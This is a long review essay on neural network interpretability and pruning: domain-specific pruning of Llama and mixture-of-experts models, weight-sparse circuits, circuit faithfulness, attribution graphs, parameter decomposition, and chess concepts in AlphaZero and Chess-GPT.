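Michaud and colleagues pruned Llama-3.2-1B for a single task, predicting the next token in Python files from GitHub. The loss rose quickly even when they removed only a small share of the neurons, but retraining soon brought it back down. After losing 50 per cent of its neurons and 20 per cent of its residual dimensions, the model needed 5,365 training steps to return to the original loss of about 1.3. At that loss, the geometric mean of the probabilities a model gives to the correct next token is about 27 per cent.

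Michaud and colleagues also removed the same numbers of components at random. The randomly pruned model started out worse than the one pruned by attribution, but at the same step its loss was almost identical, at 1.301. If Llama kept its knowledge of Python in a special set of neurons, random pruning should have destroyed half of them and put the model at a lasting disadvantage. They conclude that the model's features don't seem to divide into "Python" and "non-Python" neurons, or at least that attribution doesn't find such a division.

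The comparison was a fair test only for the neurons, because the attribution scores for residual dimensions were close to random.

Retraining may also have rebuilt what random pruning destroyed. If the recovery runs used the same batch size as the other training runs in the paper, the model was trained on up to 350 million tokens of Python in those 5,365 steps. But pruned models reached a given loss with much less data than new models of the same size. They also did better than new models trained by distillation, in which a model learns to imitate the probabilities of a larger one. So the remaining parts of Llama still held a good deal that was useful for Python, even when they had been chosen at random.

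Neurons may also be the wrong unit, since superposition can make many neurons matter to a skill that depends on very few features. The Llama result is therefore evidence against a cleanly separable set of Python neurons, but the skill could still depend on only a few features.

Michaud and colleagues did not test what the pruned language models could still do outside Python, a limitation they acknowledge. It is therefore unclear whether the removed neurons supported other skills, such as recalling Roman history, or were spare capacity.

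Their experiment on handwritten digits used a much simpler network, with 2,400 hidden neurons. After they pruned and retrained it to recognise only even digits, it could reach 97 per cent accuracy with fewer than 25 neurons, about 1 per cent of the original number. Here too, the retrained network may have solved the problem differently from the original.

Some other experiments do find specialised neurons. *Exploring the Limits of Pruning* (2026) reports that removing about 10 per cent of the neurons, starting with the most important, made models collapse on their target task but left their performance on unrelated tasks largely stable. But those models were already specialised for a task, so their neurons may divide more neatly by task than a general model's. Fine-tuning after pruning restored much of the lost performance.

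### A skill that needs broad training

Training only on Python might not always be enough to make a small model for Python, and Michaud and colleagues built an artificial task to show why. The network receives 68 bits. The first four are control bits, and each of them has its own set of four among the other 64. If one control bit is on, the network has to say whether an odd number of bits in that set is on. If all four control bits are on, it has to do the composite task, which is to answer the same question for all 16 bits together.

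Forty networks trained on an equal mixture of the four simple subtasks and the composite task, and 27 of them learned the composite task within 2 billion examples. Most of those 27 needed no more than 200 million. Another 40 networks trained on the composite task alone, and none learned it within 2 billion examples.

Parity is hard to learn because a network that has found 15 of the 16 relevant bits still does no better than guessing. There are about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 bits from 64, but only 635,376 ways to choose four. The simple subtasks let the network find the bits in small groups and then combine four intermediate answers instead of working with 16 bits at once.

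Networks with two hidden layers can compute the small parities in the first layer and combine them in the second, and they learned faster than networks with one hidden layer. But 19 of 40 networks with one hidden layer also learned the composite task from the mixture, so combining answers across layers can't be the whole explanation. The subtasks may also help just by indicating which bits matter.

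A network that has learned the composite task needs only 16 of the 64 bits to solve it. It may still use what it learned from the subtasks, because the small parities can be steps in the final calculation, but it no longer needs the practice examples or the ability to answer each subtask separately. Broad training can therefore be necessary to find a narrow computation. The grandmaster's Russian is a more extreme case, since her finished skill doesn't use it at all.

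The parity result is only an existence proof. Michaud and colleagues call the task "fairly contrived" and point out that many narrow systems learn well from narrow data. Self-driving systems, for example, don't need to be trained on internet text first. The result doesn't show whether programming or chess resembles the parity task.

### Separating skills that share neurons

If some skills can only be learned through broad training, pruning a general network afterwards looks more attractive. Michaud and colleagues tried this on networks that had learned two unrelated composite tasks, each with its own three simple subtasks. They scored neurons on the first composite task and pruned as many as they could while still recovering 98 per cent accuracy on that task with 1,000 steps of retraining. That is too little training to learn the task from scratch, so recovery meant that some of the original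 mechanism had survived, a safeguard the Llama experiment lacked.

In many of these networks, the second task also survived and recovered with a little training. Some neurons mattered to both tasks, although the tasks had no bits in common. In other networks, pruning for the first task removed the second completely. The outcome depended on the network's width and random seed, so the tasks themselves did not determine how much of the network they shared.

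To separate the tasks, the researchers trained the networks further on the first one, adding a penalty to the loss:

penalty = λ × ( sum over neurons of √(sum of the neuron's squared weights) )

The square root is the length of the neuron's list of weights, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If the squared weights add up to 1, the sum of lengths is 1 when they all belong to one neuron, but 1.41 when they are split equally between two neurons, each with length 0.71. The penalty therefore favours concentrating the weights in a few neurons and shrinking the others to nothing. After 10,000 steps of this training, the researchers could remove more neurons without losing the first task, and they could no longer recover the second at any level of pruning.

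The penalty changes which parts of a network perform a skill, so a skill that is easy to isolate afterwards may have been thoroughly mixed with others before. Gradient routing, a related method, is meant to place skills in chosen parts of the network during the original training. In Llama, the penalty made the loss rise more slowly as the researchers removed neurons, but it slightly worsened the model's predictions. Pruning without the penalty and then retraining seemed more efficient.

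### Removing the experts a domain doesn't use

Many large language models already divide their work in a way that makes pruning easier. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains many small networks, known as experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. The layer's output is

output(x) = g₁E₁(x) + g₂E₂(x) + … + gₙEₙ(x)

where Eₖ(x) is the output of expert k, and gₖ is the weight the router gives it, which is zero for every expert it doesn't pick. Qwen3-30B-A3B, an Alibaba model, has 128 experts per layer and uses eight at a time. It therefore uses about 6 per cent of its experts on any one token, which is momentary sparsity by design. A whole domain might still use all of them over many tokens.

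Dong, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Specific Pruning of Large Mixture-of-Experts Models with Few-shot Demonstrations*, tested this on DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters and 256 experts per layer. They took 25 problems from a domain and the model's own answers, and scored each expert by how strongly it contributed to processing those texts, giving more weight to tokens that the experts changed a lot. Then they kept the 128 highest-scoring experts in each layer and deleted the rest, without retraining.

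The model averaged 66.6 on eight benchmarks when its experts were chosen separately for each domain, compared with 67.2 for the full model. With 128 random experts per layer, it averaged 17.4. The choice of components evidently matters a great deal when the model isn't trained further after pruning.

*Pruning and Distilling Mixture-of-Experts into Dense Language Models* (2026) supports this explanation of the gap between DeepSeek and Llama. Its method picks eight experts per layer and then retrains the model. Choosing the experts with text from a different domain changed about a quarter of them, but after training on 0.3 billion tokens, accuracy differed by only 1.0 to 1.6 percentage points.

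Keeping only a quarter of DeepSeek-R1's experts lowered its score from 77.1 to 72.8 on the AIME 2024 maths competition and from 92.7 to 26.6 on a medical licensing exam. DeepSeek-V3-0324, which has the same number of experts but isn't a reasoning model, fell from 87.5 to 84.6 on the medical exam after the same pruning. R1's larger drop may therefore not mean that medicine needs more experts than maths. Dong and colleagues suspect that heavy pruning damages a reasoning model's ability to produce long answers even when the model keeps its knowledge of the domain.

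Other methods also preserve a chosen skill with half the experts. In *OMP-MoE* (2026), Qwen3-30B-A3B scored 89.8 per cent on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, with half its experts removed, compared with 89.1 per cent with all of them. When the researchers instead used code data to choose the experts, the model's score on a programming test fell from 93.3 to 89.6 per cent.

Some models are harder to divide. Developers usually train the router to spread tokens fairly evenly so that every expert is used, and *When Load-Balancing Goes Too Far* (2026) describes a model whose experts specialised little as a result. Any two domains shared about 45 per cent of their eight most important experts, so removing an expert to narrow the model to one domain was likely to affect other domains too.

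### The damage to other domains

Dong and colleagues also tested the pruned versions of DeepSeek-R1 outside the domain they had pruned for. The table gives the scores, with 128 experts per layer in every row but the first.

| Experts chosen for | Maths | Code | Science | Medicine | Finance | Operating a computer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pruning | 77.1 | 63.3 | 70.9 | 92.7 | 82.1 | 40.5 |
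| Maths | 79.2 | 46.1 | 46.9 | 46.4 | 58.2 | 3.5 |
| Code | 38.0 | 61.1 | 39.9 | 41.8 | 53.0 | 16.0 |
| Science | 64.6 | 53.6 | 70.1 | 75.9 | 57.5 | 4.2 |
| A mixture of domains | 75.9 | 57.6 | 70.4 | 91.2 | 58.0 | 34.2 |
| Nothing (random) | 8.3 | 21.0 | 35.0 | 57.7 | 0.0 | 7.6 |

Pruning for one domain hurts performance in others, though less when they are related. The experts chosen for science also did reasonably well on medicine. Those chosen for maths or code did worse than randomly chosen experts on the medical exam, but much better on finance.

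The row for a mixture of domains suggests the division is less sharp. One set of 128 experts came within six points of the full model on everything except finance and operating a computer. If maths and code each needed their own half of the model, a single half could not have done so well on both. Either domains share many of the experts they need, or several different sets of experts can do the same job.

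In another test, Dong and colleagues removed only the experts that ranked in the top 128 for just one of maths, code and science. Removing the maths-specific experts lowered the maths score from 77.1 to 67.3, and removing the science-specific experts lowered the science score from 70.9 to 59.1. Each removal changed scores in the other two domains by less than 2.5 points. The specialised experts therefore contribute to their own domain, but the model keeps most of the skill without them.

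The form of the answer matters as well as the subject. In *REAP the Experts*, Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues (2025) removed half the experts from Qwen3-Coder-480B, using examples of programming and software tool use to choose which to keep. The model's average on two programming benchmarks fell from 63.6 to 61.9 per cent, while its average on multiple-choice questions fell from 75.0 to 69.2. For Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model, the programming average fell from 63.1 to 62.4 and the multiple-choice average from 78.0 to 64.3.

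Most of the multiple-choice loss must have come from something other than using programming examples to choose experts, such as the loss of so many experts at once. In smaller models, when Lasby and colleagues chose experts using general web text instead, multiple-choice scores improved only slightly, while programming scores collapsed, in some cases to zero.

*What We Keep of What We Forget* (2026) reports a similar result for OLMoE, a smaller, open research model. Removing half its experts, using GSM8K to choose which ones, preserved 97 per cent of its GSM8K score but reduced its multiple-choice accuracy from 66.8 to 54.0 per cent.

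*Rethinking Calibration for High-Sparsity LLM Pruning* (2026) compared 15 sources of text for scoring a model's components. Those that best preserved general abilities tended to preserve maths and code less well. Averages over many tests can hide such trade-offs, and the paper describes earlier research suggesting that the choice of text hardly mattered as "an averaging artifact".

### Neurons inside the experts

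Different domains may need different neurons within the same expert. In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) scored the neurons inside the experts of six models, using separate samples of text on subjects such as maths, medicine and code. For each sample, they selected the highest-scoring 6.25 per cent of neurons in each layer. Two samples from the same domain shared 58 to 74 per cent of their selected neurons, while samples from different domains shared 15 to 24 per cent. Random selection would give an overlap of about 6 per cent.

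These domains do have partly separate neurons. This seems to conflict with the Llama result, but the two studies measured different things. Zhou and colleagues measured which neurons were most active in the intact model, while Michaud and colleagues measured how well a pruned model could recover. A model can have neurons that specialise in code and still learn to work without them. Neurons in mixture-of-experts models may also specialise more than those in an ordinary model like Llama.

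The separation between domains partly reflects the format of the answers. Zhou and colleagues compared two formats, model-written answers and multiple-choice questions, on the same subject or in the same language. The neurons selected for the two formats overlapped by 35 per cent on average, while those selected from different samples of the same format overlapped by more than 60 per cent. Someone who prunes a model using written maths solutions and then tests it on multiple-choice medical questions has therefore changed both the subject and the format.

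How well a pruned model keeps a skill also depends on how many domains it has to serve. When Zhou and colleagues kept half of Qwen3-30B-A3B's expert neurons, chosen for eleven domains together, the model solved only 0.6 per cent of the problems in a programming test. When they chose the same number of neurons for five domains that involve writing answers, it solved 63.4 per cent.

In *Less is MoE*, He, Zou and colleagues (2026) pruned neurons from an older Alibaba model, Qwen1.5-MoE. When they removed half the neurons in every expert, using GSM8K problems to choose which ones, the model's GSM8K score barely changed, from 35.9 to 35.0 per cent. Its score on MATH, a harder set of problems, fell from 13.0 to 4.7 per cent, so the skill they preserved was considerably narrower than maths in general. Its score on code fell from 28.6 to 5.6 per cent, but only to 20.9 per cent when they used code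 to guide the pruning instead.

They also ran the opposite test, removing the most important neurons first. Zeroing just 12 of the 1.35 million neurons in the experts reduced GSM8K accuracy from 35.9 to 0.8 per cent, while scores on multiple-choice knowledge tests fell only from 59.8 to 56.7. This result alone does not show that the 12 neurons are specific to maths.

He and colleagues traced the failure to a more general problem with the model's attention. Language models tend to direct a lot of attention to the first token of a text, whatever it is, and this "attention sink" helps to keep their output stable. Zeroing the twelve neurons cut attention to the first token by about 70 per cent in the middle layers, and the model began to repeat itself or write nonsense. It could still pass a multiple-choice test because each answer needs only one token, whereas a maths problem needs a long chain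 of correct tokens.

The twelve neurons are therefore necessary for maths but not specific to it. The results on code also suggest this, since the score there fell from 28.6 to 10.7. The same may be true of a larger group of neurons. For each of eight tests, He and colleagues identified the half of the expert neurons that mattered most. All eight halves shared 4.9 per cent of the expert neurons, compared with about 0.4 per cent if the halves were independent. Removing this shared group brought scores on every kind of test close to zero.

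A fall in maths scores after pruning can mean that the model has lost its knowledge of maths or just its ability to write at length. To tell which, one could ask the pruned model for long answers on other subjects and test its maths with questions it can answer in a single token.

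## Circuits that carry out a single behaviour

A behaviour can involve every weight in a layer and still be simple when we count in another unit. Take a layer with two inputs and two outputs, whose four weights form the matrix [3 1; 1 3], where the semicolon starts a new row. The input (1, 1) gives the output (4, 4), and changing any of the four weights changes that output. But the matrix is also the sum of two simpler ones, A and B:

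[3 1; 1 3] = [2 2; 2 2] + [1 −1; −1 1] = A + B

A turns (1, 1) into (4, 4) and B turns it into (0, 0), so on this input the layer uses all four of its weights but only one of its two components. On the input (1, −1) it uses only B. Pruning single weights would never reveal this division, which is one possible reason the pruning experiments on Llama found no separate set of Python neurons.

Researchers can deal with this problem by training networks in which single weights are already useful units, or by searching ordinary networks for better units.

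### Training a network with few connections

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small language models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to zero. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero, and they gradually reduced the number they kept over the first half of training. In their sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron in such a model takes input from only a few of the numbers that earlier layers produce, so the model can't easily spread one concept over many neurons.

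They then wrote 20 tasks, each of which is a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code. One task is to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. Another is to continue a variable's name with ".add" if the variable is a set, or with "+=" if it is a string. For each task they looked for the smallest circuit that could still do it. They gave every node (a neuron, an attention channel, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream) an on/off switch, and trained the switches to minimise

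task loss + λ · (number of nodes switched on)

where λ sets the price of a node. They mean-ablated the nodes that were switched off, using averages over the training text. The usual target was a task loss of 0.15, at which the model gives the right continuation a probability of about 86 per cent.

Gao and colleagues measured a circuit's size by counting its edges, the nonzero weights that connect its nodes. They compared a sparse model with a dense model, which uses nearly all its weights. The two models predicted Python about equally well, but the sparse model's circuits had about a sixteenth as many edges, averaged over the tasks.

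Part of this difference could come from the way they counted, because a model with few nonzero weights has few edges to put in a circuit. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) describes such a case in an image classifier pruned after training. Removing 70 per cent of the weights left the circuits with about 3 times fewer weights, and removing 90 per cent left them with about 9 times fewer. The whole network shrank by about as much, so the circuits took up no smaller a share of the remaining weights.

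Counting nodes instead of edges reduces this problem. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the experiment with models trained on simple stories and counted nodes. The sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model on two of three tasks. On the third, only two of the sparse models did, and by a smaller margin. Training with few weights therefore seems to simplify circuits, though how much depends on the task.

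### How the model closes a string

Gao and colleagues chose three circuits that looked simple and worked them out by hand, spending about a day on each. In the string-closing task, the model reads code in which a string opens with a single or double quotation mark, and has to close it with the same kind of mark.

The circuit relies on an attention head, which compares a "query" from the current position with a "key" from each earlier position and copies a "value" from the positions that match best. It works in three steps:

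1. In the first layer of neurons, one neuron responds to an opening quotation mark of either kind. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. A later attention head uses the neuron for quotation marks as its key, so it finds the place where the string opened. It uses the neuron for the type of mark as its value, so it copies the type from there.
3. The copied number raises the score of a double closing mark if it is positive and of a single one if it is negative.

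The complete circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Its four central components are two neurons, a channel that compares queries with keys, and a channel that carries the value. These four components have 41 edges in total, so the task uses fewer than a quarter of their connections. Some nodes mean the same thing throughout the training text, but others also respond to things outside the task.

The query hardly varies with the text, so Gao and colleagues describe it as a constant. To check this, they held it at one value across all the training text. This raised the loss about 18 per cent as much as setting the channel to zero did, so the description is close but not exact.

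### A rule that fails on long lists

In the bracket-counting task, the model has to close a list with "]" if the list is flat, or with "]]" if it is a list inside another list. An attention head that gives every earlier token equal weight produces a signal for the depth of nesting:

depth signal = (opening brackets so far) / (tokens so far)

A second head compares this signal with a threshold to get a yes-or-no answer. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. After ten tokens, a flat list has one opening bracket and a signal of 0.1, while a nested list has two and a signal of 0.2, so the model gets both right. After twenty tokens, the nested list's signal has fallen to 0.1, so the model closes only one bracket.

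Gao and colleagues predicted from the circuit that long nested lists would cause this error, and the complete model made it. They also caused the opposite error by placing a comment with unmatched opening brackets before a flat list. Long lists caused the first error in dense models of similar ability too. These predictions are better evidence for the account of the mechanism than the circuit's score on the task, because a wrong account could reproduce the right answers but would be unlikely to predict new mistakes.

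This circuit is less tidy than the one for strings. The simplified diagram has 7 nodes and 4 edges, but the channels involved have 283 edges to the rest of the network. The description also leaves out 11 attention channels and 48 neurons, which have another 1,217 edges. Gao and colleagues removed some duplicated parts by hand and strengthened others to compensate. They doubt that anyone could trace this circuit without examples of the task to guide the search.

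### Circuits that the intact model does not use

The pruning shows that each circuit is sufficient for its task. Each is also necessary, since performance collapsed when Gao and colleagues ablated it. But a circuit that is both necessary and sufficient can still be unfaithful, meaning that it does the task differently on its own than it does in the intact model.

Drori found several circuits that were not faithful. In one task, the model had to continue phrases such as "when Rita went out," with "she" or "he". Drori replaced this with a nonsense task in which the right continuation was "when" after a woman's name and "is" after a man's. Nothing in ordinary stories would teach a model this rule, yet pruning found a circuit that followed it more than 95 per cent of the time, using about 30 nodes compared with about 10 for the real task. Searching through many possible circuits can therefore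 produce one that performs a skill the model doesn't have.

Another circuit produced the right pronouns by a different method from the intact model's. In the intact model, an attention head attends from the last word back to the name. In the pruned model, the same head attended equally to all the words, which worked only because the remaining value channels were almost inactive on everything except names.

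Drori also pruned a model on sentences with two people of opposite sexes, where the right pronoun referred to the first person. A circuit can choose the right pronoun by matching the sex of the first person or by picking the opposite of the second person's. Of 100 pruning runs, 77 reached the target, and Drori tested those circuits on sentences with two men or two women. Many gave almost no probability to the right pronoun, as a circuit would if it picked the opposite of the second person's sex. The intact model got 81 per cent of these sentences right, so it can't have been relying on that rule.

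Drori mostly set ablated nodes to zero because this gave smaller circuits, but accepts that setting them to their average values might have given more faithful ones. With averages, the pronoun task needed about 100 nodes. The results are therefore a reason for caution about the search for circuits, but they don't refute the particular circuits that Gao and colleagues describe. The bracket circuit also correctly predicted how the intact model would behave on unfamiliar inputs, a test that many of Drori's circuits failed.

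Gao and colleagues don't claim that their circuits are fully faithful. In their early experiments, resampling ablation was a much harder test than mean ablation.

### The price of sparse weights

A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as a dense model of the same ability. Modern chips process solid blocks of numbers faster than scattered ones. Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping their models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they expect no leading model will ever be built this way. Within that range, though, making a model wider without adding nonzero weights improved its predictions of code and shrank its circuits.

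They also tried to explain a dense model by training a sparse one alongside it, with learned maps that translate between the two models' activations at each layer. They then changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model, which became much more likely to write a single mark where a double one belonged. A similar change to a signal for lines that should end in a colon had a weaker effect. These results suggest that the dense model also represents the type of quotation mark and whether a line should end in a colon, but they don't show that its circuits are as small as the sparse model's.

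### Attribution graphs

Most research on ordinary models leaves their weights dense and looks for sparse features instead. An attribution graph shows how features led to a model's output on a single prompt. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) describes its parts. The nodes are the tokens of the prompt, the active features and the possible next tokens. An arrow from node s to node t has the weight

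contribution of s to t = (activation of s) × (effective weight from s to t)

If a feature for France has an activation of 2 and an effective weight of 0.3 on the next token "Paris", it adds 0.6 to that token's score.

The features come from transcoders. A transcoder is a wide substitute for a layer's neurons, trained to reproduce the layer's output with only a few features active at a time. Researchers replace the neurons with transcoders and trace the contributions through this replacement model.

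They also freeze the attention, as *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) explains, which means they take the positions each head attends to from the original run. In the string-closing task, such a graph could show the type of quotation mark reaching the end of the string, but not how the head located the opening mark. According to Gao and colleagues, later research has begun to explain attention patterns too, though the explanations are seldom simple because the work is spread across heads. They add that the connections between features are noisy when averaged over all text, so researchers need a new graph for each prompt.

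The replacement model may also reach the same output by a different route than the original model. *DifFRACT* (2026) tests for this in an image generator by removing one feature at a time from the original model and comparing the effect on other features with the effect the graph predicted. The agreement was about as good as in a similar, though not identical, test on a language model.

Even a faithful graph doesn't show what share of its features a model uses, because the total number of features depends on the transcoder size the researcher chooses. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, in a study described below, trained transcoders with room for about 4,000 and 32,000 features, and the number of features in use grew almost in proportion. Most of the additional features were narrower versions of existing ones. If one feature for brackets splits into eight, a prompt may still activate only one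 of them, so the share of bracket features in use falls by a factor of eight even though the model hasn't changed.

### Splitting the weights themselves

Parameter decomposition splits a network's own weights into components instead of using a replacement model. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) aims for components that add up to the original weights and are each as simple as possible, with as few as possible needed for any one input.

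The latest version of the method comes from Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. They write each weight matrix as

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each component reads how strongly one pattern v is present in the incoming activations and writes another pattern u in proportion. In the example, A reads (1, 1) and writes (2, 2). A matrix can have more components than rows or columns, so the method can separate computations that are in superposition.

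A second network estimates each component's importance g for each token, on a scale from 0 to 1. Multiplying the component by any number from g to 1 should leave the model's output unchanged. A component with an importance of 1 therefore stays fully on, while one with an importance of 0 can be on, off or anywhere in between, in any combination with the others.

This requirement is stricter than removing all the unimportant components at once. Suppose one component adds 5 to the score of a word and another subtracts 5. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, so both would appear irrelevant in a simple pruning test. The stricter test keeps both because removing only one changes the score by 5. There are far too many combinations to test them all, so Bushnaq and colleagues sample some at random and use an adversary, a procedure that searches for the most damaging ones.

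They applied this to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. The decomposition found 9,972 components that were ever important. On average, 205 of them (2.1 per cent) mattered for any one token. The table shows how well the model predicts text using only some of the components. The last column shows what share of its original training the full model had needed to predict equally well.

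| Components in use | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All components | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Important ones, with the rest partly on at random | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only those with any importance | 2.94 | 11.8% |

So the 2.1 per cent don't do everything the model does. Running them alone lowers the typical probability of the correct token from about 6.7 to 5.3 per cent, a difference that took most of the model's training to gain.

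The decomposition also fails when an adversary searches for long enough. After 20 steps, the adversary could shift the model's predictions moderately, by 0.83 on a standard measure of divergence. After 320 steps the shift was 40.2, so components the method had labelled unimportant could ruin the output. Bushnaq and colleagues want more robustness, but not complete robustness, because an unlimited adversary can exploit random noise in parts that really are idle.

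The 2.1 per cent figure also leaves out more than half of the parameters, because Bushnaq and colleagues didn't decompose the table that turns tokens into activations and activations back into tokens. That table holds about 39 million of the 67 million parameters.

### Six components or 150

After "The princess lost", the model gives the word "her" a probability of 0.586. In one of two searches for the components behind this prediction, Bushnaq and colleagues turned off everything they could and found that six components were enough. Four carry the information that a princess is female from one word to the next, and two respond to the verb and raise the scores of pronouns. The same six also predict "her" after "The lady lost".

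With only these six components running, the probability of "her" was 0.895, well above the intact model's figure. This is suspicious, because part of the model's method shouldn't do better than the whole. When an adversary could turn the other components back on in any combination, the probability fell below 0.0005. The six are therefore enough only when the other components are off. In the intact model, other components promote other words, and something has to suppress them.

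The adversarial search found a set of 150 components. Under attack, this set kept the probability at 0.443, so even it is incomplete. The numbers were similar for a second example, predicting the closing bracket in "< u , v >", where the simple search needed 14 components and the adversarial search needed 158.

Bushnaq and colleagues think that most earlier research on circuits has the same weakness, because it turned off everything outside the circuit at once. Gao and colleagues didn't use an adversary, so their 12 nodes may also be too few. The problem could be milder in their models because each node has few connections through which others could interfere, but no one has reported testing this.

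### Whether the parts match human concepts

Some of these parts have obvious names, such as "type of quotation mark". If the natural abstraction hypothesis is right, such parts should be common. But people chose and labelled these examples, and people are good at finding a concept in a handful of cases.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested single weights more systematically. They ablated a weight, collected the places in the text where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short rule for when the weight matters. One weight, for example, mattered near words for speech, such as "called" and "shouted". They then ablated the weight everywhere except where the rule applied, and calculated

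recovery = 1 − (loss with the rule − normal loss) / (loss without the weight − normal loss)

Suppose the normal loss is 2.000 and ablating the weight raises it to 2.010. If restoring the weight only near words for speech lowers the loss to 2.002, that recovers 80 per cent of the increase. Restoring it everywhere else should then recover almost none. A rule for where to restore the weight passed if it recovered at least 75 per cent of the increase, restoring the weight everywhere else recovered at most 25 per cent, and the rule applied to no more than half of the text.

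On new text, 15 per cent of the nonzero weights in a sparse Python model and 9.6 per cent in a sparse model of simple stories reliably passed, compared with 1.5 and 0.4 per cent in two dense models. About a quarter of the weights with the largest effects in the sparse models passed. So sparse training makes single weights easier to describe, but most still have no short description that works. Even a rule that passes describes only when a weight matters, not what it does.

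Dense models may do better when we look at components instead of weights. In the model that Bushnaq and colleagues split into components, one attention component responds to the word "it", another to "and", "or" and "but", and a third to the titles and opening lines of documents, especially scientific papers. But a component that helps to represent "princess" as female also responds in scientific contexts unrelated to women. For a broader test, the researchers gave a language model sets of texts in which all but one activated the same component, and asked it to pick the odd one out. Once they ignored components of very low importance, the language model did about as well as it did with transcoder features.

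The bracket circuit shows how part of a model can fit a concept on ordinary inputs without matching it. Gao and colleagues call the circuit's signal "nesting depth", but it is the share of tokens that are opening brackets, which tracks depth only in short lists. Dense models made the same error, which suggests that different networks may learn the same summary. That would support the idea that minds converge, although the shared quantity here would not be what programmers mean by depth.

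### What a choice between two answers leaves out

A task with two possible answers measures less than the skill it comes from. If two continuations have the scores a and b, and no others count, the probability of the one with score a is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

p is 95 per cent whether the scores are 5 and 2 or −5 and −8, though a model with the second pair of scores might never write either continuation. Because p depends only on the difference between the scores, the circuit leaves out anything that raises both equally. The string-closing circuit therefore covers the choice of which quotation mark to use, but it doesn't have to include whatever makes the model end the string at that point or predict a quotation mark at all.

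These decisions can depend on different parts of a model. In the model that Bushnaq and colleagues studied, the probability of ">" after "< u , v" is 0.547. Removing one component lowers it to 0.158, removing another lowers it to 0.243, and removing both lowers it to 0.046. With both removed, the model tends to predict other closing marks, such as ")". The two components therefore help determine the kind of bracket, while others help predict that some bracket will close. Testing only the choice between ">" and ")" would reveal the components that affect that choice but could miss the rest.

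Mean ablation hides more of the background because it keeps whatever part of a node's activation is the same on every input. Gao and colleagues averaged over Python code, so whatever their models represent about Python in general stays in place. Bushnaq and colleagues found a component that shows how much a constant can matter. In the last layer, their circuit for ">" has three attention outputs. Removing two lowered the probability only from 0.547 to 0.498, but removing the third essentially destroyed the prediction. They think this component mainly keeps other activations at their usual size, so it probably carries little information about brackets, but the model can't close a bracket without it.

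Gao and colleagues also gave their models a separate table that stores how often each token follows each other token. The vocabulary has 2,048 tokens, so the table has about 4.2 million entries, none of which count towards the size of a circuit. In the string-closing task, the table can't favour one answer over the other, because the last token is the same in both versions, but it can make a closing mark more likely in general.

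Mean ablation still detects more than activation patching. In the task with sets and strings, the model first copies the variable's name to the place where the code defines it. At the end, it uses the name to find that place and retrieve the type. Patching would miss the copying step because the two examples in each pair share a variable name. An average over all code doesn't contain that particular name, so mean ablation reveals the step.

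### From one behaviour to a whole skill

A skill such as writing Python consists of many behaviours, so its size depends on how much their circuits overlap. Bushnaq and colleagues repeated their first example with a prince instead of a princess, for which the model predicts "his". The adversarial search found 160 components, 95 of which also appeared at the same position in the 150-component circuit for the princess. Together the two sentences need 215 components, 65 more than the princess sentence alone.

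Other components take part in almost everything the model does. Two that direct attention to recent words matter for 96.7 and 99.8 per cent of all tokens, and both appear in the circuit for closing brackets. Because circuits share components like these, the total size of a skill's circuits is smaller than the sum of their individual sizes, but removing one skill's circuits would also affect other skills.

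The 205 components per token are a case of momentary sparsity, because the model needs about 2 per cent of its components at any one moment but all 9,972 over the whole range of text. The share that a skill needs lies between the two, and none of these experiments measures it. The circuits for behaviours that involve long-term aims may also be much larger than those researchers have traced so far. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI progress, presumed in a comment on a summary by Gao and colleagues that the circuitry for a model's high-level goals would take far more than two neurons and two attention channels.

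Bushnaq and colleagues suggest decomposing a model on only one kind of text, which would take less compute and find just the components relevant to that text. If someone did this for Python and for other subjects, the overlap would show how much of the model is specific to programming and how much is used for every subject.

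## What is known about chess in neural networks

Researchers have studied the internals of several neural networks that play chess, but nearly all of those networks learned only chess. These studies can show how much of a position a network uses to choose a move, but not whether a skill leaves the rest of a broad world model unused, because a chess-only network has no information about subjects like coffee or tax law. Testing the grandmaster example properly would require a general language model that also plays chess, and researchers know much less about how those models choose their moves.

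### Human concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath and colleagues (2021) used linear probes to look for human chess concepts at every layer of its network and at successive stages of training. The concepts ranged from simple board patterns to the terms that the chess engine Stockfish uses to evaluate a position. The probes recovered many of these concepts, at least in part, although AlphaZero had never seen a human game.

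This is some evidence that different minds arrive at the same summaries. But the researchers chose the concepts in advance, so the probes could only find ideas that people already had. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) extracted concepts from AlphaZero that seemed to go beyond human chess knowledge. Four grandmasters got better at solving positions involving these concepts after studying examples. AlphaZero's concepts therefore only partly overlap with human ones.

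Chess-GPT is a language model trained only on the written records of games. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) used linear probes to recover the board from the model's activations. Probes show only that a concept can be decoded, but Karvonen also edited the model's internal representations and could make it play better or worse, which is better evidence that the model uses them.

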